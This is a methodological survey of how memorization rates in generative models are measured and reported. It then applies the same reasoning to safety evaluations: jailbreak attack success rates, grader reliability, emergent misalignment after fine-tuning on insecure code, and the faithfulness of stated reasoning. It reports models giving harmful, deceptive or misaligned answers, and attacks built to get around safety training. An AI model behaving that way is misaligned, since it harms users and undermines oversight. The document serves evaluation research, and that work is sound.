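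| Anything sharing 5 tokens in a row | 69% | 1.1% |

After exact deletion, the passages the model could still complete included the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution and standard text from websites. After the strictest filter, they were mostly patterns such as the alphabet, the ten times table or a repeated heading. The strictest filter also removed almost a third of the training data, so some of the last drop may come from training on less text.

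In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took new texts, such as a recent news article, and produced up to 2,000 altered versions of each. In some versions they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, and in others they randomly changed the case of letters. Models trained further on these versions could often write out the original, even when a normal search for shared runs of tokens would not match any version to it. A dishonest developer could use this method to train on test questions without leaving obvious overlap.

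Cooper and colleagues reply that Liu and colleagues left near-duplicates of the deleted passages in the training data. If the definition of membership counts near-duplicates as members of the training data, the model had seen the deleted passages, and completing them is evidence of memorization rather than a counterexample.

The reply is convincing about the 40% figure, but Liu and colleagues had largely made the same point already. They randomly chose six passages that the new models could still complete, and found close matches for all six. One match was the Sixth Amendment with only a few words missing. On a draft page in the slides, Liu attributes the exceptions to near-duplicates or harmless generalisation, and still calls completing a text "strong evidence" that it was in the training data.

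The reply doesn't fit the remaining 1.1% as well, because few close copies can have survived a filter that removes anything sharing five tokens. A model can also continue the alphabet without having seen a particular list. A better reply is that unseen lists of the same kind would score just as high, so a researcher with matched controls wouldn't claim memorization.

The 40% isn't a false positive rate either, because Liu and colleagues tested only passages that the first model had already completed. Such passages tend to occur in many versions, so the share would probably be far lower for passages chosen at random. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the exact-deletion experiment with 1,000 passages and a different model, and reports that many of the memorized texts were licences and other boilerplate.

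Liu and colleagues therefore establish that searching for exact copies isn't enough to show that a text is unseen. The 12 contaminated Wikipedia passages show why this matters when choosing controls. Liu and colleagues don't establish that models commonly reproduce long, distinctive passages without having seen something very close to them. Cooper and colleagues show how to turn a completion into evidence of memorization, but their test can't determine how close a training text must be to a candidate for the candidate to count as seen.

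### Reference models

Instead of comparing different texts under one model, a researcher can compare the same text under the tested model and a reference model that didn't train on it, as Meeus and colleagues did for code. This helps because some texts are simply easier to predict than others. Here is an invented example:

| Text | Probability under the tested model | Probability under the reference model | Ratio |
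|---|---|---|---|
| A copyright notice | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10 |
| A paragraph from an obscure novel | 10<sup>−20</sup> | 10<sup>−40</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> |

The copyright notice looks more memorized than the novel if we compare only their probabilities, but less memorized if we compare the ratios. Carlini and others used this idea in 2021 in the first study of extraction from language models. According to Cooper and colleagues, the basic search in that study returned many false positives, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or "I love you" repeated many times. Carlini and others filtered these out by keeping only texts whose probability was unexpectedly high given the probability from a smaller model or how much an ordinary compression program could shrink the text.

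The main difficulty is finding a reference model that wasn't trained on the same text. If it was, the ratio will be close to 1 and the researcher will miss the memorization. This is a real risk with web text, which most developers use. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL as one of their reference models, assuming that a passage both models can complete is probably a general pattern. But GPT-2 XL may also have been trained on some of the same standard texts.

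If the tested model is better than the reference model, the ratio will be high even for texts that neither has seen. A model that gives every token a 10% higher probability than the reference, such as 0.55 instead of 0.50, has a ratio of 117 over 50 tokens. The ratio therefore needs a threshold too, and matched controls can provide it, since the conformal test works with any score chosen in advance. Meeus and colleagues' study would have been stronger with such controls.

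The cleanest solution is to plan the comparison before training. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one model in each pair on ordinary web text and the other on the same text plus book passages, biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each extra text to occur 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

The model trained without the extra texts is close to an ideal reference model, because those texts make up only 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one. The texts randomly assigned 0 copies are also excellent controls, because they differ from the rest only by chance. To keep these controls out of the training data, Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 training documents that matched any of the extra texts.

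This design avoids most of the problems with controls from after the cutoff, such as new topics and changes in style. But it is expensive, and outsiders can't use it to study a model that somebody else has already trained. A developer could spend less by leaving a random sample of documents and their near-duplicates out of training and keeping them as controls.

### Held-out images

The same approach works for image generators. Suppose a developer sets aside 999 photos at random, trains a model on the rest and generates a large number of images. Each photo's score is its highest similarity to any generated image, measured, for example, with the copy-detection embedding SSCD. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score among the held-out photos. A training photo that scores higher is probably memorized, because held-out photos rarely score that high by coincidence.

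Setting the threshold with held-out images treats blue skies differently from the one-third rule, which compares an output's distances to its two nearest training images. A generated sky will be about as close to a held-out sky as to a training one, so it won't count as evidence of memorization. But a threshold based on skies may be too strict for photos of cars. The researcher can use separate controls for each kind of photo, or choose a score that already accounts for how common similar images are.

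Near-duplicates can spoil this comparison as well. If every photo in a collection has one near-duplicate and the developer holds out a random half, about half of the held-out photos will have their near-duplicate in the training data. The developer should therefore keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split, but identifying them requires a similarity threshold, which is what the test was meant to provide.

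Some researchers instead check whether each output is closer to the training data than to the held-out data. This comparison requires the two sets to be the same size. Whitbread, Palmer and Jenkinson (2026), in *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging*, trained diffusion models on measurements from brain scans and held out 20% of the participants. With such a split, the training set is four times as large as the held-out set, so an output's nearest neighbour will usually be in the training set even if the model has memorized nobody. Using only a random quarter of the training data in the comparison would remove this advantage.

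### Choosing the tolerance

Controls make it clear what a threshold means as evidence of memorization, but they don't measure how much similarity is harmful. Suppose a model completes a person's ten-token address with a probability of 60%. In the Wikipedia experiment, a suffix of that length needed more than 95% to pass at the strict setting, so this address would fail, even though most people who used the prompt would get it. A model may also reproduce a standard software licence with near certainty, which is strong evidence of memorization but does no harm.

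Researchers also still have to choose the tolerance, which is the number of edits a passage can contain and still count as a copy. One passage that Liu and colleagues deleted came from a genealogy website that uses the same wording on the pages for different surnames. The new model still completed the page for the surname Mienert-barth, taking the name from the prompt. If the tolerance is zero, the model had never seen this passage and was generalizing from similar ones, but if the tolerance is large enough to cover a change of surname, the model had seen the passage many times and had memorized it. Both descriptions are accurate. A researcher interested in personal data might prefer the first, and one interested in website text the second.

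A researcher can run the conformal test separately for each tolerance. A looser tolerance also makes unseen texts easier to match, so the threshold may rise. For *The Hunger Games*, it rose from 10<sup>−27</sup> for exact copies to 10<sup>−26</sup> with up to five edits. Suppose the test gives memorization rates of 2.6%, 3.9% and 4.7% for tolerances of 0, 5 and 10 edits, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%. All three rates are equally well supported as evidence of memorization, so which one to report depends on how many words can change before the copy stops mattering.

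## Reporting how the rate depends on the threshold

Readers will disagree about how many words can change before a copy stops mattering. Researchers can let readers choose their own cutoff by publishing the rate at every threshold. This takes little extra work because they already have the similarity scores and only need to repeat the count at each threshold.

### Drawing the curve

The plot has the threshold on the horizontal axis and the share of items that reach it on the vertical axis. One line shows the training items, another shows the controls, and a mark shows the threshold the researcher chose in advance. Cooper and colleagues plot their Wikipedia results in much this way, with 95% confidence bands.

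Suppose a researcher tests two models, each on 10,000 suffixes from its training data and 10,000 matched controls. Every suffix is 50 tokens long, so each edit lowers the edit similarity by 0.02. Here are six points from each curve, with invented numbers:

| Edits allowed | Similarity threshold | Model A, training | Model A, controls | Model B, training | Model B, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
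| 0 | 1.00 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 5.0% | 0.1% | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 0.86 | 5.3% | 0.2% | 7.0% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 5.7% | 0.5% | 8.7% | 0.8% |
| 15 | 0.70 | 7.0% | 1.6% | 11.1% | 2.9% |

Model A tends to reproduce a passage exactly or not at all, while model B often changes a few tokens. Model A has the higher rate at thresholds of up to three edits and model B at thresholds of five or more, so the curves cross at about four. Either developer could pick a threshold at which its own model has the lower rate. If one curve were above the other at every threshold, the choice of threshold would not affect which model had the higher rate.

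The local slope shows how much the reported rate depends on the exact threshold. Write *G*(*k*) for the rate when *k* edits are allowed. Around five edits, the slope is approximately

$$\frac{G(7)-G(3)}{7-3}$$

This is (7.0 − 4.2)/4 = 0.70 percentage points per edit for model B and 0.15 for model A. Allowing a sixth edit would therefore raise model B's rate by about 12.5% and model A's by 3%. A researcher with room for one sentence can write "5.6% with up to five edits, rising by 0.7 points per edit".

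The controls show where loosening the threshold stops being useful. Raising the limit from 10 to 15 edits increases model A's rate by 1.3 points, but it also increases the rate for its controls by 1.1 points, so most of the additional matches are probably predictable text.

Sampling error matters most near a crossing. With 10,000 passages, a rate of about 5% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.4 points. The two models' intervals overlap at five edits, so the researcher shouldn't claim much about which model copies more at that threshold. The difference is clear at zero edits and at ten.

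### Which conclusions survive

Large differences in the measured rate usually remain when the threshold changes. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists larger models, duplicated training data and longer prompts among the factors that earlier studies found to increase measured memorization. In Cooper and colleagues' test on *The Great Gatsby*, the largest Llama 2 model reproduced 15 to 18 times as many passages as the smallest under each of the three rules.

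Absolute rates depend on the matching rule. On the same Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 32B's rate ranged from 0.61% to 2.57% under four rules. Percentage changes can be just as sensitive. Webster's counts imply that removing duplicates cut copying by 94% or 53%, depending on the kind of copy. Even rankings can change. The ranking of short and long suffixes did when Cooper and colleagues compared them at the same false positive rate.

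In *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of picture a diffusion model memorizes first. They trained models on 8,000 small greyscale pictures of sneakers and one other kind of item, such as bags or coats, and generated 500 pictures at each of 32 points during training. An output counted as a copy under the one-third rule for distances, and a kind of item counted as memorized once a third of its outputs were copies. Of the nine other kinds, the models memorized all but trousers before sneakers, whose pixels vary the least.

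Because memorization has no single definition, Nicoletti and colleagues repeated the analysis with thresholds of a sixth and a twelfth of outputs instead of a third. The timing of memorization still depended on the pictures' properties in much the same way.

This is good evidence that the choice of share doesn't drive the result. But the study also uses one third as the distance ratio that defines a copy, and it never varied that ratio. The ratio could favour varied pictures. The rule is stricter where training pictures are close together, and sneakers look alike, so a sneaker has to be closer to its original than a bag does to count as a copy. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Nicoletti and colleagues' mathematical model doesn't use the distance rule and also predicts that varied pictures come first. Repeating the count with ratios of one half and two thirds would help settle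 the question without new pictures.

### Two thresholds and a grey zone

Instead of choosing one threshold, a researcher can choose two and treat the scores between them separately. Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, did this to build an alarm that goes off while a model is still generating a copy. They needed clear examples of copies and original pictures, so they compared 25,000 outputs of a CIFAR-10 model with its training images using SSCD:

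| Highest SSCD score | Label | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | Memorized | 2,881 | 11.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | Ambiguous, excluded | 17,015 | 68.1% |
| Below 0.5 | Generalized | 5,104 | 20.4% |

Single SSCD thresholds in earlier work ranged from 0.4 to 0.95, so labels at the two ends of the scale are easier to defend than any one cut-off, and they also allow a clean test. Jing and colleagues used held-out generalized pictures to set their detector's alarm threshold for a target false alarm rate of 5%, much as in the conformal test. Their preferred version flagged more than 99% of the memorized pictures and 4–5% of the generalized ones.

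The drawback is that two thirds of the pictures have no label. The model's memorization rate could be anywhere from 11.5% to 79.6%, depending on how many of the ambiguous pictures are copies. In practice, the alarm would also run on those pictures, and if half of them set it off, they would cause nearly three quarters of all alarms. Jing and colleagues claim no guarantee for this group and say that less clear-cut cases need further work.

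The grey zone may also be this large because 0.5 is a poor lower threshold for such tiny pictures. In Somepalli and colleagues' studies, only 1–2% of Stable Diffusion's outputs scored above 0.5, compared with about 80% here. Real copying may explain part of the gap, since the training data included 100 pictures with 50 extra copies each.

A middle category can also have a meaning of its own. Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models*, sorted pairs of real and generated brain scans into three classes. Duplicates differ only in things like noise, brightness or position, similar scans have minor anatomical differences, and all other pairs are different. Scardace and colleagues trained an embedding for these scans and chose thresholds of 0.6 and 0.85 by trying values in steps of 0.05. They then compared the results with labels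 from three experts on 13,170 pairs:

| Class | Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Below 0.6 | 97% | 83% |
| Similar | 0.6 to 0.85 | 55% | 80% |
| Duplicate | 0.85 or more | 89% | 92% |

The middle class has the lowest precision, which isn't surprising, because pairs can land there by mistake from either side. A second threshold adds another boundary, and pairs near it are as hard to classify as pairs near a single cut-off.

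Scardace and colleagues also shifted both thresholds by random amounts and found that accuracy fell only gradually. However, they don't show how much these shifts change the memorization rate, which they define as the share of training scans with at least one duplicate among the generated scans. That rate depends only on the upper threshold, and it can change while accuracy stays nearly constant if the new errors all go in one direction.

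When the scans were aligned, SSIM, the standard formula that the embedding imitates, matched the expert labels with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 99.98%. Scardace and colleagues attribute this to the alignment. But people rarely agree that closely even with each other, so the SSIM scores may have influenced the labels.

A grey zone between duplicates and non-duplicates works best when the researcher reports how many items fall inside it and gives the rate with and without them. People can then judge a sample of those items, where their time is most useful. However, the grey zone only postpones the decision about whether a "similar" brain scan exposes a patient.

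### Reading developers' reports

Developers know their training data, so they can run tests that outsiders can't. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models, describes a test on more than 700,000 training documents, using 50-token prefixes and suffixes. For approximate memorization, it uses the same rule as the Gemma 3 report, an edit distance of up to 10%, but doesn't specify whether the edits are in tokens. If they are, the rule allows up to five edits in a 50-token suffix, and paraphrasing it as "similarity above 0.9" would exclude every output with exactly five.

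Google found that its newer Gemini models memorize much less than its older ones, but it published the rates only as bars on a logarithmic scale. A reviewer would ask for the numbers and for a control test on unseen documents, which matters more as rates fall. If a model's memorization rate were 0.05% and unseen texts matched 0.02% of the time, predictable text would account for 40% of the apparent memorization.

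A reviewer would also ask for the rate at more than two thresholds. *Gemini 2.5* gives the ratio of approximate to exact memorization as 1.5 for the first Gemma models and 14 for Gemini 1.5, and for Gemma 3 it was about 24. As exact copying becomes rarer, the total depends more on the tolerance chosen. Google considers approximate copies less severe, which may be true for some purposes, but the Munich court found that lyrics with changed punctuation still infringed.

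Google reports finding no personal information in the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 outputs that counted as memorized. Its detection tool tends to flag too much, so this is reassuring about those outputs. But the tool checked only outputs that passed the 10% rule. If a model reproduced a phone number correctly and then wrote something else, the output would fail the rule and go unchecked.

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) applied the same rule to about a million training samples. They tested VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example, and detected no exact or approximate memorization. The result also holds for every stricter tolerance, because an output that fails to match with 10% edits allowed also fails with fewer. If the true rate were 3 in a million, a million random samples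 would have only a 5% chance of containing no copies, so the rate for text sampled this way is probably below 0.0003%.

The formal guarantee also depends on near-duplicates. It covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens and treats repeated sequences as separate, although some documents could occur up to seven times. The privacy protection also reduces the model's accuracy. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, compared with 40% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size.

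Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, tested two open Swiss models by adding passages from public-domain books to the training data between 1 and 128 times and leaving others out as controls. They then scored 500-token continuations by Rouge-L. This is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the original. In the earlier ferry example, the output keeps seven of the eight original words in order, so it scores 0.88.

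With 500-token prompts and greedy decoding, the larger model scored 0.178 on average for unseen passages and 0.188 for passages it had seen 128 times. Unrelated texts score about 0.18 because they share common words. This baseline isn't a threshold, and it doesn't mean the model memorized 18% of anything.

This average equals the area under the whole threshold curve and, like Shilov and colleagues' average BLEU scores, can hide rare copies. The rise of 0.01 could mean that every passage gained five matching tokens, or that about 1.2% of passages went from the baseline score to a perfect copy's score. Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore help the reader by also reporting that 22 of 10,672 passages scored at least 0.7. All 22 came from famous texts such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays.

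Near-duplicates explain these failures. To prevent memorization, the developers had the model skip some tokens of each passage during training, and whether it skipped a token depended on the 50 tokens before it. A different line break changes that decision, so the model could learn words from one version of a poem that it had skipped in another.

The three reports differ in these ways:

| | *Gemini 2.5* | Sinha and colleagues | Hernández-Cano and colleagues |
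|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Over 700,000 training documents | About 1 million training samples | 10,672 book passages |
| Suffix | 50 tokens | 50 tokens | 500 tokens |
| Result | Share within 10% of edits | Share within 10% of edits | Average Rouge-L |
| Unseen texts for comparison | None described | None described | Yes |

Comparisons within each report are the safest. Google's graphs support the claim that its newer models reproduce less of their training data, but they don't show why, because the data changed as well. VaultGemma and the Gemma 2 series share a data mixture, so comparing them gives better evidence of the effect of privacy training, although VaultGemma is smaller. It is also fair to compare the passages repeated 128 times in Apertus's training with those left out of it.

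The two Google reports apply the same rule to different samples, so comparing their figures is reasonable for differences of ten times or more. But nobody can rank Apertus against Gemini from these figures. That would require running the 50-token test on a sample of Apertus's training data, which anyone can do because the data is public.

### Running every defensible combination

A threshold curve varies the threshold and holds the other choices fixed. The behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed specification curves to vary all the choices together. The researcher lists the defensible options for every choice, calculates the result for each combination, and plots the results from lowest to highest. A grid below the plot shows which options produced each result.

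Suppose a researcher tests two prompt lengths, two decoding methods, three similarity measures, four thresholds for each measure, and two denominators. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 96 rates. Only the prompts and decoding methods require new outputs, so the researcher runs the model under four settings and computes all 96 rates from those outputs. If the rates range from 0.5% to 6%, and every rate above 3% comes from the longer prompts, readers should question the choice of prompt length before the choice of a similarity measure such as BLEU.

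The main objection is that some combinations are more defensible than others. Three good specifications might give rates of 4%, 5% and 6%, with a median of 5%. If a developer adds four versions of exact matching that each give 1%, the median falls to 1%, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. Some combinations also make no sense for a given purpose. BLEU, for example, is the wrong measure for finding leaked phone numbers.

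This is a strong objection to treating the curve as a vote, but a weaker one to using it to find out which choices matter. A researcher can reduce the problem by deciding on the purpose first, giving a reason for each option before seeing any scores, and marking one combination as the main result. Critics can then remove the options they reject and look at the remaining results.

### A checklist for reproducible rates

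To reproduce a memorization rate, another researcher needs to know:

- the purpose of the measurement, and which differences between two items it ignores
- the exact version of the model, and any filter on its outputs
- where the tested items came from, how the researcher sampled them, and how many had near-duplicates in the training data
- the length of the prompts, their position in the original documents, and any added instructions
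- the decoding method and its settings, the number of outputs per prompt, and their maximum length
- any changes before comparison, such as removing punctuation or resizing images
- whether the researcher compared each output with its expected source or with the whole training set, and the search settings
- the formula for the similarity score, its unit (characters, words or tokens), and the version of any embedding model or language-model judge
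- the threshold, whether a score exactly equal to it counts, and any minimum match length or probability
- who chose the threshold, on what evidence, and whether they had already seen the results
- the source and number of the controls, the checks for contamination, and the controls' rate at the same threshold
- the number of copies and the number it was divided by, with a confidence interval
- the number of items in any grey zone, and the results of any human check
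- the individual scores, or at least the rate at enough thresholds to redraw the curve

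## Applying the procedure to other safety properties without sharp boundaries

Most of this checklist would also suit studies of harmful answers, misaligned behaviour or misleading explanations. Researchers who study these also give each output a score or a label, choose a cut-off and report a percentage. But it is harder to say what the score should measure for a harmful answer, because there is no original to compare it with, as there is when researchers check a suspected copy against the training text.

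### Concepts, definitions and measurements

Social scientists have long had this problem, because they study things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or political ideology. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that computer scientists tend to confuse such a concept with their method of measuring it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) add a step between the two in *Position*, which is to define the concept explicitly.

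One example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The concept is reoffending, which the tool's documentation defines as a new arrest within two years. The measurement is a score from 1 to 10 based on records and interviews. Even a score that predicted arrests perfectly could be a poor guide to crime, because the police don't catch every offender and sometimes arrest innocent people.

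A measurement can also fail when the definition is fine. Britain's Universal Credit system bases benefits on a claimant's monthly income, which it calculated by adding up wages paid in a one-month window. Somebody paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could have both payments fall in one window, and the system would then record a monthly wage of £2,000.

Wallach and colleagues use the copying of training data as one of their examples. Defining copying involves deciding whether 30 matching tokens are enough and whether a translation counts, while measuring it involves checking whether a search found all the matching passages. One reason to keep the two separate is that a novelist can help with the definition without knowing how BLEU works. Jacobs and Wallach add that people who seem to be arguing about formulas are often arguing about values.

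Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement reflects the concept it is meant to measure. No single test can establish it, so researchers collect several kinds of evidence. These are the most useful ones here:

| Kind of validity | What the researcher asks | Example from near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Exact matching leaves out near-copies |
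| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same concept? | BLEU and a five-edit tolerance found mostly the same passages |
| Discriminant | Does it avoid measuring something else? | Short suffixes partly measure how predictable a text is |
| Consequential | What happens when people rely on it? | A filter against exact copies made a model look safer than it was |

### Harmful answers

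To measure how well a model refuses dangerous requests, researchers send it many such requests, often altered to get around its safety training. They report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that led to a harmful answer. Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so they usually use a grader, which may be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or a language model with instructions.

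Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers of this kind. Only 5 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the grader. So in many of these studies, the people who built the grader, possibly for another purpose, decided what counted as harm.

Wan and colleagues then ran eight graders on the same 1,040 answers, half from a small version of Llama 2 and half from a small version of Llama 3. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by a written rule, and judged 4.2% of Llama 2's answers and 5.0% of Llama 3's harmful. The graders' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

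All eight graders agreed on 928 of the answers. They disagreed on the other 112, more than twice the 48 that the human labeller considered harmful, so the share of answers a grader flags as harmful depends heavily on how it treats borderline cases. In one of these, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two graders flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody.

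Moving the cut-off also changes the rate. One grader, a language model, rated each answer from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above gives a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s, as some published studies do, gives 1.3%. Another grader used a scale from 0 to 10, and its rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% as the cut-off moved, because most of its scores were near one end or the other. A rate this stable shows that the cut-off hardly matters, but the grader could still be wrong.

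A total can also look right by accident. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 58 answers and the human labeller flagged 48, but they had only 13 in common. The tool missed a lot of fake news because it has no category for misinformation, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. By its count, Llama 3 was less safe than Llama 2 (7.7% against 3.5%). A classifier called HarmBench gave the opposite result (1.9% against 4.4%), although that difference could be due to chance. The graders did agree about large differences. They all found one of two attacks more successful than the other, by between 58 and 91 percentage points.

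Human labels are a useful check, but they also depend on a definition. Wan and colleagues' labeller counted instructions for making a weapon as harmful even if they wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 answers from 1 to 5, and those rated 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful, whether or not the information was accurate. That rule is suitable for testing whether a model obeys dangerous requests, but not for testing whether its answers would help a criminal.

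An automatic grader had already flagged all 6,642 of those answers, but people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On a balanced selection of the same answers, four other graders did little better than chance. The sample left out every answer the original grader had marked safe, so these results make graders look worse than they would on the full set of answers. The eight graders in the other study gave the same verdict on 89% of answers, most of which were refusals. Graders seem to be reliable on plain refusals but much less reliable on answers that look harmful, which are the ones that determine the rate.

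### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate measures its quantity well. Comparing the share of patients who survive two years on a new drug with the share who survive three years on an old one would fail the first condition.

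Studies of harmful answers have also compared success rates that were measured differently. In one, a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. But the researchers generated 392 answers per request for the new attack and picked the one most likely to be a success, and generated only one per request for the older attack. A request that produces a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries. Memorization studies have the same problem when one researcher counts outputs and another counts prompts that led to at least one copy.

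The grader's errors can also make two equally safe models look different. If *α* is the true share of harmful answers, and the grader flags a share *r* of the harmful answers and *f* of the harmless ones, the expected rate is

$$r\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

This is the earlier correction for a language-model rater, solved the other way round. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each model's answers are harmful, and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from either model. The reported rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%:

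| | Harmful answers found | Harmless answers flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

A single accuracy figure for the grader would not reveal the problem. The researcher has to check both kinds of error separately for each model.

Sometimes a safety score is misleading because the test requests aren't clearly harmful. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests includes a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's 10 requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. Answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. A model that gives helpful answers to such questions gets a worse safety score.

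Researchers can build a control group from refusals that mention bombs, or from answers to innocent questions about chemistry, and report how many the grader flags. However, someone first has to decide that these controls are harmless, and that decision depends on the same disputed definition. Researchers do not need such a judgment to establish that a model has not seen a book published after its training.

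### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. They called this emergent misalignment. To measure it, they had a language model score each answer's alignment with human values and its coherence, both from 0 to 100. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

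The coherence rule is meant to ensure discriminant validity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that without the rule, the misalignment rate would rise whenever a model began to write nonsense.

Many later studies use the same numbers. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) calls them "established thresholds from prior work". *Conditional misalignment* (2026) keeps the cut-off of 30, but in one variant raises the coherence cut-off to 99 so that only very coherent answers count.

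Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers again under slightly different rules:

| Training data and judge | Misaligned if below 30 | Misaligned if 30 or below | Below 30, weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal dataset, GPT-4o mini | 26.87% | 42.00% | 32.71% |
| Unpopular tastes, GPT-4o mini | 3.72% | 9.62% | 5.88% |
| Unpopular tastes, GPT-5 mini | 8.02% | 12.87% | Not available |

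The judge tends to give round numbers, and about 15% of the answers in the top row scored exactly 30. If a paper reports only "a threshold of 30", the share of misaligned answers could be 27% or 42%, depending on whether a score of exactly 30 counts as misaligned. The weighted score avoids this by averaging over all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge assigns a probability of 60% to a score of 30 and 40% to a score of 20, the weighted score is 26, which counts as misaligned under either rule. The choice of judge still matters, because GPT-5 mini found more than twice as many misaligned answers as GPT-4o mini under the usual rule.

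The model in the lower two rows was trained on harmless data about unpopular tastes in things like art and music. Gupta and colleagues also trained a model on harmless answers that mention manure or stool samples, and 4.52% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Both weighted rates are slightly above the 4.01% that another study reported for a model trained on misaligned code.

Harmless training might really make a model behave worse, so these rates can't simply be subtracted as false positives. Matches on unseen texts in a memorization test can be, because a model can't have memorized a text it never saw. The comparison with harmless training shows that a rate of 5% isn't evidence that malicious data had a special effect, but it can't show whether the judge was wrong about those answers.

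Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used closer controls. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers. They then compared each trained model with the original on eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. The control models barely changed, so the bad answers in the training data probably caused most of the effect.

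They report each change as a share of the largest possible increase:

$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

This choice also affects the result. Gemma 4 31B's answers already counted as deceptive 70% of the time before the extra training. The rate rose by about 12 percentage points on average. The formula converts that rise to a shift of 0.43 because the rate had so little room left to increase. A rise of 12 points from zero would give a shift of 0.12.

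Domingues and colleagues kept the cut-offs of 30 for alignment and 50 for coherence, but also tried 15 combinations, with alignment cut-offs from 10 to 50 and coherence cut-offs from 30 to 70. The order of the eight models hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.984. Only neighbours among four closely matched models swapped places. The models' shifts ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, so most models were too far apart for a different cut-off to reverse their order.

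Similarly, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that a training method reduced misalignment in over 96% of 75 runs at every alignment cut-off from 20 to 40, but the average reduction ranged from 1.6 percentage points at a cut-off of 20 to 6.7 at 40. The paper takes this as a sign that the method mostly removes milder cases. That may be right, but the percentage points alone can't show it, because fewer answers score below 20 than below 40 even before training. Dividing each reduction by the misalignment rate before training at the same cut-off would account for this difference.

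The choice of what to score seems to matter more than the choice of cut-off. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that many studies use, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Among pairs of models with identical misalignment rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

The two judges that Domingues and colleagues used agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.80) but less well with a human annotator (about 0.60, and only 0.44 and 0.36 for deception). The annotator's sample included many difficult answers by design, which explains part of the difference. Still, two language models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is poor evidence that either is right.

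A study may also need a cut-off for the whole model. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) calls a model "dangerous" if more than 6% of its answers are misaligned, a cut-off chosen using calibration data. With 72 scored answers, a model needs at least five misaligned answers to get the label. A 5% cut-off, which did almost equally well in calibration, would lower that to four, so a single answer can decide whether a model is called dangerous.

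### Stated and actual reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers hope to catch problems by reading it. This works only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer, which researchers call faithfulness. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) tested 12 open models on multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint (such as a professor's opinion) that pointed to a wrong answer. Young then checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in the 10,276 cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.

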